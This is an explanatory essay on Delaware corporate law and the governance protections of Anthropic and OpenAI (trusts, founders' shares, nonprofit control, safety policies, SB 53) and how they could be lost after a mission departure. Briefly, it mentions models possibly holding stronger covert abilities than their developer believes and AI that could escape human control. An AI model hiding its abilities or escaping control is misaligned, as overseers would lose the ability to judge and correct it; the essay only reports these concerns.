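# When a safety-focused AI company can lose its governance protections for departing from its mission

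## What the protections are and what it means to remove them

Governance protections are legal arrangements that shield a company's mission, or the people who run the company, from pressure by investors or others. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), rely on them. Each has raised billions of dollars from investors while declaring a mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and each presents its legal structure as a way of keeping to that mission when it conflicts with profit. Both operate through Delaware corporations, so Delaware law settles most questions about their structure. If such a company departs from its mission, some people will want to remove its protections, and others will fear their removal. Whether anyone can remove a protection, and whether doing so would help, depends on which protection it is, because they serve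 different purposes.

### The ordinary corporation

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, and the directors choose the chief executive, who hires everyone else. When Anthropic explained its own structure in 2023, it listed three reasons this default keeps directors attentive to stockholders: stockholders can remove directors, stockholders can sue them for breach of fiduciary duty (the duties of care and loyalty that directors owe), and directors often receive part of their pay in stock. Nobody else has the right to elect directors, remove them or sue them for such a breach.

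A company's governance rules are in its certificate of incorporation, the binding founding document filed with the state, and its bylaws, the internal rules that rank below the certificate. In Delaware, the board proposes a change to the certificate, and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the certificate sets a higher bar. Stockholders can generally change the bylaws without the board. An investor who holds most of the votes can therefore replace the directors, have the new ones propose an amendment, and pass it. Governance protections work by blocking at least one of these steps.

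### Six protections

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may pursue more than stockholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its first public sale of shares, its directors must balance those interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The certificate defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. PBC status frees directors more than it constrains them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the people affected gain no right to sue and that courts defer to directors on how to balance these interests. OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, has also been a PBC since October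 2025.

A company can give a trust the power to elect directors, as Anthropic has done with its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The LTBT has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special share, Class T, which lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside counsel, describes the LTBT as a "purpose trust", meaning that the trustees serve a stated purpose, which mirrors Anthropic's own, and have no named beneficiaries. The trustees also appoint their successors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, and Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a reading of the final prospectus, adds that it does not set strategy in the board's place.

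Under nonprofit control, a charity holds the power that a controlling stockholder would otherwise have. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It held only about 26% of the equity when the present structure took effect, so its control comes from special rights attached to its Class N stock. The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI preserves that control for as long as the Foundation holds the stock. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it generally carries no votes.) The Foundation alone may appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that follows the restructuring, describes its power to remove them as "non-exclusive". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported the Delaware attorney general's announcement as giving the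 nonprofit sole power to both appoint and remove directors. This difference could decide a dispute, so it is worth reading the documents themselves before relying on a summary.

A profit cap limits investors' returns. From 2019 to 2025 OpenAI was a capped-profit company, in which returns stopped at a set multiple of the investment, as high as one hundred times, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, and its equity holders now own ordinary stock.

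A founders' controlling share changes how votes count. At Anthropic, a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits. New share issues cannot dilute it. Such arrangements, which lawyers call dual-class stock, have become common. According to figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

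A staggered board slows turnover. Directors sit in groups, usually three, and only one group stands for election each year, so an investor with a majority of the votes normally needs two annual elections to take control of the board. Companies once widely used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, though most large US companies have moved to electing all directors every year in this century. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, Anthropic's board will become staggered once the founders' share has gone, so one protection for the people in charge will replace another.

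### Shielding a mission and shielding managers

A trust or a nonprofit that elects directors protects the mission from everyone, including the company's own managers. A founders' share or a staggered board protects managers from investors. People discussing AI companies tend to confuse the two, since both weaken investors and companies defend both by appealing to the mission. But when managers depart from the mission, the first kind of protection still guards it, while the second makes it harder for investors to stop them.

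Suppose that Anthropic's executives released a model that the company's binding safety commitments forbade. If stockholders responded by abolishing the trust, the executives would keep whatever they had gained from the release and would no longer face the one outside body with power to replace most of the board. Removing this kind of protection after misconduct rewards the misconduct. If the founders' share ended instead, the same executives would face stockholder votes that they no longer controlled, which might have some corrective effect.

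Removing the protections might not bring the company back to its mission. Voting power would pass to public stockholders, most of whom bought shares to make money, and they could well want more of the conduct that led to the removal. A return to the mission is more plausible if a mission guardian, a body with power to hold the company to its mission, stays in place. Libnanews notes that the trust would keep its appointment rights if the founders' share ended first.

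| Protection | Whom it restrains | Whom or what it shields | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust that elects directors | Directors, managers and investors | The mission | Independent trustees |
| Nonprofit control | Directors, managers and investors | The mission | The nonprofit's board |
| Profit cap | Investors and staff who own equity | The nonprofit's claim on very large profits | The nonprofit, as recipient of the excess |
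| PBC status | Directors, weakly | The mission, and directors whom stockholders sue for weighing it | Nobody in particular; only stockholders can sue |
| Founders' controlling share | Investors | Founders who manage the company | The founders |
| Staggered board | Investors and would-be acquirers | Sitting directors and the managers they support | Nobody in particular; it is a rule about elections |

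PBC status is hard to place in the table because it both requires directors to weigh the public benefit and gives them a defense when a stockholder complains that they sacrificed profit. The discretion to balance profit and public benefit also lets directors who have neglected the mission defend a commercial decision. Removing PBC status would remove both the duty and the defense.

Anthropic would dispute this classification of the founders' share. Its filing describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*), and on that view the share makes them guardians of the mission. This argument has some merit while the founders are more committed to the mission than the investors who would otherwise outvote them. But it fails in the case considered here, where the company has departed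 from its mission under the founders' own management. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) raises a different objection, that guardian bodies like these are "agents without principals" who answer to nobody and can damage both investors and the mission. Its main example is Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts of Unilever, divestment by several US states and a series of lawsuits followed.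 In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

If guardians can fail this badly, removing one doesn't always reward managers for misconduct. Fried and Reiter see value in Anthropic's "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of stockholders end the trust. Fried predicted in an interview with Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) that the trustees would back off rather than be removed. The evidence is thin, since by Fried and Reiter's own count only three companies have ever had such guardians. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. A larger problem is that stockholders can use the switch against any trustees they dislike, and trustees who cost investors money by enforcing the mission are more exposed to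 it than trustees who quietly let the mission go. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds the same bias in the right to enforce the trust in court, which belongs to the company and to groups of its stockholders. They might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who permit unsafe and profitable strategies.

### Four ways to lose a protection

The simplest way to lose a protection is for it to expire under a written term, which lawyers call a sunset. Anthropic's founders' share ends when too few founders remain in the company that holds it, without anyone having to prove anything about the mission. Lichtenberg observes that the trust's share has no expiry date.

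Voters can choose to amend the protections without giving a reason. Morley and colleagues describe a harmonised set of procedures for changing the trust's terms. Some require the trustees' consent, but a supermajority of stockholders can change the terms without it. Ben & Jerry's shows how quickly an owner can act when it has the power to change the rules. As Unilever spun off its ice cream business into the Magnum Ice Cream Company in 2025, the new parent amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. This immediately made the board's chair and two other independent directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new parent's code of conduct, which left only the two directors the parent had appointed.

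Courts and regulators can also end a protection, or stop others from ending it. The displaced Ben & Jerry's directors asked a federal court in early 2026 for permission to challenge the bylaw changes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had this power over OpenAI. In 2025 they let the company drop its profit cap but insisted that nonprofit control remain. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts this as one of 20 concessions in the resulting agreements. The attorneys general had that leverage because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Anthropic didn't, and no attorney general has the same leverage over its trust.

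A protection is hollowed out when it loses its practical force without any document recording the change. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and its supplier of computing power. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone, though the nonprofit's legal rights had not changed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that AI companies had guarded against the wrong people by weakening stockholders and then giving large equity stakes to employees and suppliers, who could cripple the company by walking away.

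Protections that lose their substance gradually are harder to judge. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that all but one of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sat on the board of the company the nonprofit oversees, and that the group could find no public evidence of staff dedicated to that oversight. The lack of public evidence proves little about what happens inside. The one exception among the directors, Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. A committee that can delay a release still provides some protection, even if its members are part-time. Vacancies can also be a sign of weakening. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found that two of Anthropic's first five trustees had stepped down without replacement, and Lichtenberg reported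 that four of the five seats were filled by October 2026.

### Two meanings of "charter"

In corporate law, "charter" usually means the certificate of incorporation, but a report that an AI company has "violated its charter" may mean another document. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 gives the company's name "as specified in its charter", and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had amended its "corporate charter" to create the trust's shares. Anyone can get a copy of a company's certificate from the state. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* draws on a copy obtained this way. A court can undo corporate acts that violate the certificate.

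The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of it while he worked at OpenAI. Its best-known promise is to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could publish the Charter without a stockholder vote or a state filing, and breaking it is not in itself a breach of corporate law.

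But other documents can give such a statement legal weight. Investors in the capped-profit company received a notice that the principles in the OpenAI Charter took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Under the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI Group had to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it carries out its mission. A promise in the Charter may therefore bind OpenAI through one of those agreements, even though the Charter alone would not. A critic who claims that the company broke such a promise has to identify which agreement made it binding and who can enforce it.

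## Showing that a company has departed from a binding commitment

Any legal claim that an AI company has departed from its mission also needs a binding document and someone who can enforce it. A critic first has to find the source of the commitment and judge how binding it is, then determine whether the company broke, amended or reinterpreted it, and finally consider what evidence an outsider can get.

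### How much force a commitment has

A commitment is binding when someone outside management can enforce it and management can't rewrite it alone. The table ranks the usual sources of binding commitments, strongest first.

| Source of the commitment | Who can enforce it | Can the company change it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate of incorporation | Stockholders, in the Delaware courts | No. The board proposes a change and stockholders vote on it |
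| Agreement with a regulator | The regulator | Normally no. The regulator has to consent |
| Statutory duty | Whoever the statute names, often a public official; for the PBC balancing duty, only stockholders | No. Only lawmakers can change it, though a company can sometimes escape by changing its legal form |
| Contract | The other party | No. The other party has to consent |
| Published safety policy | Normally nobody outside the company, unless a statute covers the policy | Yes, usually with the board's approval |
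| Public statement | Nobody, unless the statement misled consumers or investors | Yes, at any time |

The order is rough, because a supplier with a precise contract may restrain a company more than a certificate clause that no stockholder wants to enforce, and a regulator may choose not to act on an agreement. The "no" beside the certificate also depends on who holds the votes. Managers who are large stockholders, as Anthropic's founders are, can propose an amendment as directors and help pass it as stockholders, unless another class of stock has a veto.

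Companies state their purpose broadly in the certificate of incorporation, partly because amending it is slow. Their safety policies are more specific, with thresholds, deadlines and named officers, but tend to be less binding. So the promises that are easiest to prove broken are often the ones no outsider can enforce.

### Breaking, amending and reinterpreting

A company breaks a commitment by acting against the words in force at the time. It amends the commitment by changing those words through its own procedure. It reinterprets the commitment by keeping the words but reading them to allow what it wants to do. Normally only a breach supports a legal claim, so a critic has to establish when the conduct took place and compare it with the version in force then.

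The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, includes breaches, a loosened requirement and an ambiguous one. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These breaches were small, and Anthropic judged the risk minimal. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, so the same delay would no longer be a breach. The company had also replaced some of its test tasks without updating the policy, and it described the requirement to update as one possible reading of an ambiguous passage. By version 2.2, from May 2025, the policy included a rule that where it was unintentionally ambiguous, the company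 would follow the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

A company can also amend a commitment just when it needs the change. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shortened the list of insiders that its stricter security standard, ASL-3, had to protect against, and the company put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. Anthropic explained that the threats in question came mostly from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and much less from theft by the few employees able to steal the model. That may well be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the earlier standard.

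A company doesn't breach a policy by openly amending it, provided it follows its own procedure. The amendment may still be evidence that the company has departed from a commitment higher in the table, such as the purpose in its certificate.

### What an outsider can see

Changes of wording are the easiest to prove. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, with the changes marked for most versions. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, by the software developer Willison (2026), compares the mission descriptions in the OpenAI nonprofit's annual tax filings. In 2024 OpenAI cut the description from several sentences to one, which doesn't mention safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) highlights the loss of the word "safely". Dated filings like these prove that the words changed, but they are weak evidence of how the company behaved.

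Outsiders mostly depend on the company for evidence of its conduct. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), describes how the company reviews models before using them internally and lists limitations, including that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. Anthropic removes some material before publication. It commits to a full outside review only when a report both covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, and has redactions that would stop a reader from judging its conclusions. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but doesn't assess whether the results were safe.

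Board minutes, staff objections and the trustees' advice would show more about motive, but they are private. Stockholders of a Delaware corporation can demand some board records if they have a proper purpose, and a lawsuit that survives an early motion to dismiss can lead to the disclosure of much more. Employees can also provide evidence, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that discourages staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

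Executives' remarks can serve as evidence even when they contain no promise. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the risk of losing control of AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the groups quote leading figures from all five companies acknowledging severe threats. Such quotations help show that a company knew of a danger, but a plaintiff must still show that the company broke a duty.

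### Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause

In 2023, Anthropic's first RSP publicly committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models. PC Gamer quoted those words when the commitment disappeared. Version 2.2 specified that if a model in training matched or exceeded one that required ASL-3 security, and that security wasn't ready, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

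Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stronger safeguards are mostly recommendations, and about them Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations:

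- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it meets or exceeds their overall standard.

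Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when a promise to pause would be most burdensome. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests had left it unable to show clearly whether models had crossed the policy's thresholds, the US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and a single company might find the highest safeguards impossible to implement. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". The policy also argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan,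 the chief science officer, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Fortune judged that the new policy left Anthropic significantly less constrained by its own rules.

The collective-action argument is serious, and a director could accept it in good faith. Its weakness is that Anthropic was always most likely to have to keep the promise when rivals were pressing ahead. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus has his sailors tie him up because he expects to want to break free, and a commitment to pause is likewise meant to hold when the company wants to abandon it.

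The old promise was less firm than critics sometimes suggest. A footnote in version 2.2 let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Pausing was still the default unless such an event justified an exception. Under the policy in force since February 2026, Anthropic may continue by default and must delay only under particular competitive conditions.

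The change was to a published safety policy, which is near the bottom of the table and which Anthropic calls voluntary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The trustees could therefore advise on the change but not veto it, although their power over board seats gives their advice some weight. The company amended the policy openly, publishing the new text and its reasons and logging the change, and nothing public suggests that it breached the policy. To make a legal claim, a critic would have to argue that the amendment itself betrayed the purpose stated in the certificate.

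In April 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to clarify that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave the trustees power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This strengthened oversight but did not restore the commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the policy sets no condition a model must meet before release, and that the company can drop even its promise to be careful while in the lead whenever it changes its mind.

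### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the effort and later counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the law professors Lawrence Lessig, Katharina Pistor and Laurence Tribe, and Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts.

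The statement's one solid piece of evidence of a departure is that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. "Quietly" is a poor description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained in public. The other charges concern conduct that no named commitment forbids. The signatories don't cite a clause that Anthropic broke or identify anyone who could enforce one. *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, points out that they also made no concrete request of investors and that the lobbying record is mixed. Anthropic stopped short of formally endorsing SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but publicly supported its successor, SB 53. Some signatories, such as a co-founder of the rival developer xAI, have commercial interests of their own. The criticism could still be right, since a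 company can deserve blame for abandoning a promise even when doing so is lawful.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered similar charges from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including the abandoned commitment to pause and the company's heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei cited decisions that had cost the company money, including the delay of a model called Mythos and a clash with the US Department of War over the use of its models.

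Twelve days after the statement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. He also announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay of at least six weeks is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic will never slow down alone. The February amendment had made such a delay voluntary, however, so Anthropic could have reversed it freely.

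### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

The OpenAI Charter promises to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it, which is more dramatic than Anthropic's promise to pause. The promise applies only to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

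On its own, OpenAI's Charter is a public statement, which puts it at the bottom of the table. If the company's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general make the Charter binding, those officials could raise a violation. A rival laboratory isn't a party to the agreements, so it would probably have no claim of its own.

Even an attorney general willing to enforce the commitment would struggle with its wording. The Charter doesn't assign an independent body to decide whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, what counts as AGI, or whether the rival's chance of building it has passed one half. OpenAI could answer that no rival was closer to AGI than it was, or that the closest one wasn't careful enough. The Charter describes only what a typical trigger "might" be and leaves the details to later agreements. It never specifies what assistance OpenAI owes, so the commitment is closer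 to a promise to negotiate than to a promise to stop competing.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles that omits the Charter's promise to step aside for another project (Euronews, 2026). Altman had written that the way to counter the pull of AGI was to share the technology broadly, so that nobody holds "the ring". New principles don't necessarily repeal the old ones, particularly if an agreement with a regulator still refers to them. A critic would have to find out whether OpenAI replaced the Charter and whether it needed anyone's consent to do so. Without that information, the omission shows that the company no longer advertises the promise, but is weak evidence that it has broken it. OpenAI could have broken the promise only if the condition that triggers it had been met, and the best evidence of that, a rival's private forecasts of its own progress, is unavailable to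 outsiders.

### How law hardens soft promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turns part of a voluntary safety policy into a legal duty. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their models internally. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

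Only the state's attorney general can sue under these provisions, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share offering, so the penalty would hardly matter to it, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would matter more.

SB 53 is much more effective against breaches of a developer's framework than against amendments to it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The developer also chooses most of the framework's content. Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking the RSP isn't automatically a violation of SB 53. Calvin complained that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Even if SB 53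 had covered the RSP, Anthropic could have dropped its commitment to pause as long as it published its reasons, and it did publish them.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework prescribed for that level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. An attorney general would have to decide whether that was a fair reading or an excuse. The law has been in effect for less than a year, so there is little evidence of how strictly the state will read such documents.

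The law could also weaken again. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But a federal statute could override the state laws, and a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have displaced significant parts of them.

Consumer law applies to promises that no AI statute covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its dealings with Facebook show how a nonbinding promise can become legally binding. The agency accused Facebook of breaking its own privacy promises and obtained a binding order in 2012. In 2019, after the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion. California also lets consumers sue over false advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme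 court allowed a suit over Nike's public defense of working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. Voters have since limited such suits to people who lost money or property, so a Claude subscriber would have to show that a false safety claim had led them to pay.

Investors have stronger legal tools, and Anthropic's public offering gave them more. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued in an offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in its registration statement without proving intent to deceive. For other statements, they normally have to prove intent or recklessness. Courts tend to dismiss claims over vague assurances, such as a commitment to safety, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A false statement about something specific, such as completing certain tests before every release, is far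 riskier for the company. A promise that the company later withdrew publicly is a poor basis for a suit, especially if the company had always reserved the right to change it.

Investors can also recover only financial losses. If abandoning a safety commitment raises profits and the share price, stockholders have no loss to claim, even if the mission suffers. Consumer and securities laws are meant to compensate people, punish the company or stop the deception, so neither gives a court an obvious reason to end a founders' share or dissolve a trust.

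### Why "responsible development" is hard to prove abandoned

Violating the purpose stated in the certificate of incorporation would be the most serious departure, but it is also the hardest to prove. Anthropic's commitment to responsible development sets no threshold or deadline. It also combines conflicting aims, since developing AI quickly can be irresponsible, while refusing to develop it could leave the field to less careful companies. Anthropic's defense of its February amendment relies on the second point. A company can defend almost any commercial decision in a similar way, because revenue pays for safety research and a strong market position gives the company influence over the rules.

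A critic can use the company's earlier statements to argue for what the clause means. For example, the critic could argue that if Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause when safeguards fell behind, it regarded pausing as part of responsible development. The company can reply that it always described the RSP as a living document and that it has learned more in the two and a half years since. A court would have to decide whether the new view was an honest judgment, and judges are reluctant to second-guess directors on technical questions that divide experts.

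A long run of amendments that each weaken a commitment would make a better case than a single amendment, since each might be defensible alone while together they remove the original constraint entirely. Anthropic's changes have gone in both directions. It added Risk Reports and outside review but dropped the commitment to pause. The most persuasive evidence would be internal documents, such as minutes in which directors approved a release for purely commercial reasons, or a safety assessment that they asked staff to rewrite. A critic with such documents wouldn't need to define responsible development, because the documents would show that the directors hadn't tried to pursue it.

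## The removal conditions written into Anthropic's share structure and trust

No express condition ends any of Anthropic's governance protections because its directors ignored the mission, even if documents prove that they did. The written terms that can end the founders' share or the trust's power depend on how many founders remain, on votes, and on the consent of whoever holds the power. A departure from the mission therefore matters only if it leads a founder, a voter, or a holder of the power to act, and some of them would be the people accused.

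Besides Class F for the founders and Class T for the trust, Anthropic has three classes of stock. Public investors own Class A, which carries one vote per share. Strategic partners own Class N, which has the same claim on profits but no general vote. Drawing on the final prospectus, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the stock and Google's at 13.4%, and both hold Class N. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E, which has no claim on profits and votes only on a few matters.

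| Written term | Who can set it off | Does a departure from the mission trigger it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class F ends because too few founders remain | Founders who leave or lose their eligibility | Only if it costs founders their places |
| Class F ends because the founders' company dissolves | Presumably the founders | No |
| An amendment to the certificate removes Class F | The board, a majority of the general vote and the founders' company | No, and the founders can refuse |
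| Class T converts into ordinary stock | The trustees, together with large stockholder majorities | No |
| A supermajority changes or ends the trust | Before the offering, stockholders; since then, on one reading, founders and employees | No, but voters need no reason |
| A court removes a trustee | The few parties entitled to enforce the trust | No. The trustee's own conduct counts, and the trust survives |

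### How the founders' share ends

Libnanews reports that Founder LLC, the company that holds the Class F share, has seven members with one vote each, regardless of how much stock they own. Four of them can therefore direct more than half of the general vote, and Dario Amodei can't do it alone.

If a majority of the continuing founders can't agree, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock, subject to a quorum. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer who compared the seven drafts of the S-1 admits that giving the tie-break to the public was not an obvious idea.

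The share has no expiry date. Once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic buys the share back for nothing. The buyback therefore comes at least 540 days, or about a year and a half, after the number of eligible founders falls below three. If the share keeps its votes until then, as one would expect, the last two founders could direct 50.1% of the vote throughout.

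Anthropic also wrote in its S-1 that the seven co-founders will "initially" be the only members of Founder LLC, which leaves room for others to join. If a new member could count as an eligible founder, the founders could keep the share in existence indefinitely by admitting successors.

A safety failure can affect this sunset only through the founders' careers. Popular pressure or exhaustion might lead some of them to resign. If eligibility depends on still working at Anthropic, a founder whom the board dismissed would also stop counting. The trust elects most of the board, so the trustees could then, in principle, end the founders' share by choosing directors who dismiss five of the seven founders. This is unlikely, given how OpenAI's staff reacted to the dismissal of one chief executive.

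Once Class F is gone, Class A holders decide general matters and fill the board seats that the trust doesn't control. They can't replace those directors quickly, because the board is then staggered. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove a director of a staggered board mid-term only for cause, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and a disagreement about safety strategy isn't normally cause. Class A holders would have to show serious misconduct by the director or wait for that director's next election.

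Investors can't vote the founders' share away. Under Delaware law, an amendment to the certificate that would harm a class of stock's special rights needs a separate vote of that class, in addition to the usual board proposal and majority vote. Founder LLC is the only holder of Class F, so it could block such an amendment even if it lost the general vote. Delaware courts have sometimes let a merger extinguish a class's rights without that separate vote, but a merger normally also needs a majority of the voting power, which the founders hold.

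A lawsuit against the Class F share itself is not promising either. The Legal 500 reports that Cloudflare's founders are being sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's business court, for trying to add founder control seven years after the company went public. A stockholder has also sued Meta over a stock dividend meant to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. Anthropic created Class F before it sold any shares to the public and disclosed it on the cover of its prospectus, so public investors had notice of it when they bought. A later step to prolong the founders' control, such as admitting successors, would give investors a better case.

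### A vote after a safety failure

Suppose Anthropic releases a model in breach of its own safety policy and the model does serious harm. Every Class A holder except the founders wants the founders' share to end, and all seven founders refuse. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder kept about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the offering, or 1.6% of the total voting power. Together, the seven hold about 11.2% of the total voting power in addition to the Class F votes.

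| Voter | Share of the general vote | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founder LLC, through Class F | 50.1% | Against |
| The seven founders, through their own Class A stock | About 11.2% | Against |
| All other Class A holders | About 38.7% | In favor |

The proposal fails by about 61% to 39%. It would fail even if the founders voted their personal stock in favor, because the Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote and all the Class A stock together carries 49.9%. The people who bought in the public offering hold only 6% to 7% of the general vote. They paid about $81 billion, at $83 a share, for just under a billion shares, or roughly 13% of Class A.

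The proposal might never reach a vote, since only the board can put it forward. Investors could ask for a nonbinding vote, which the founders would also win.

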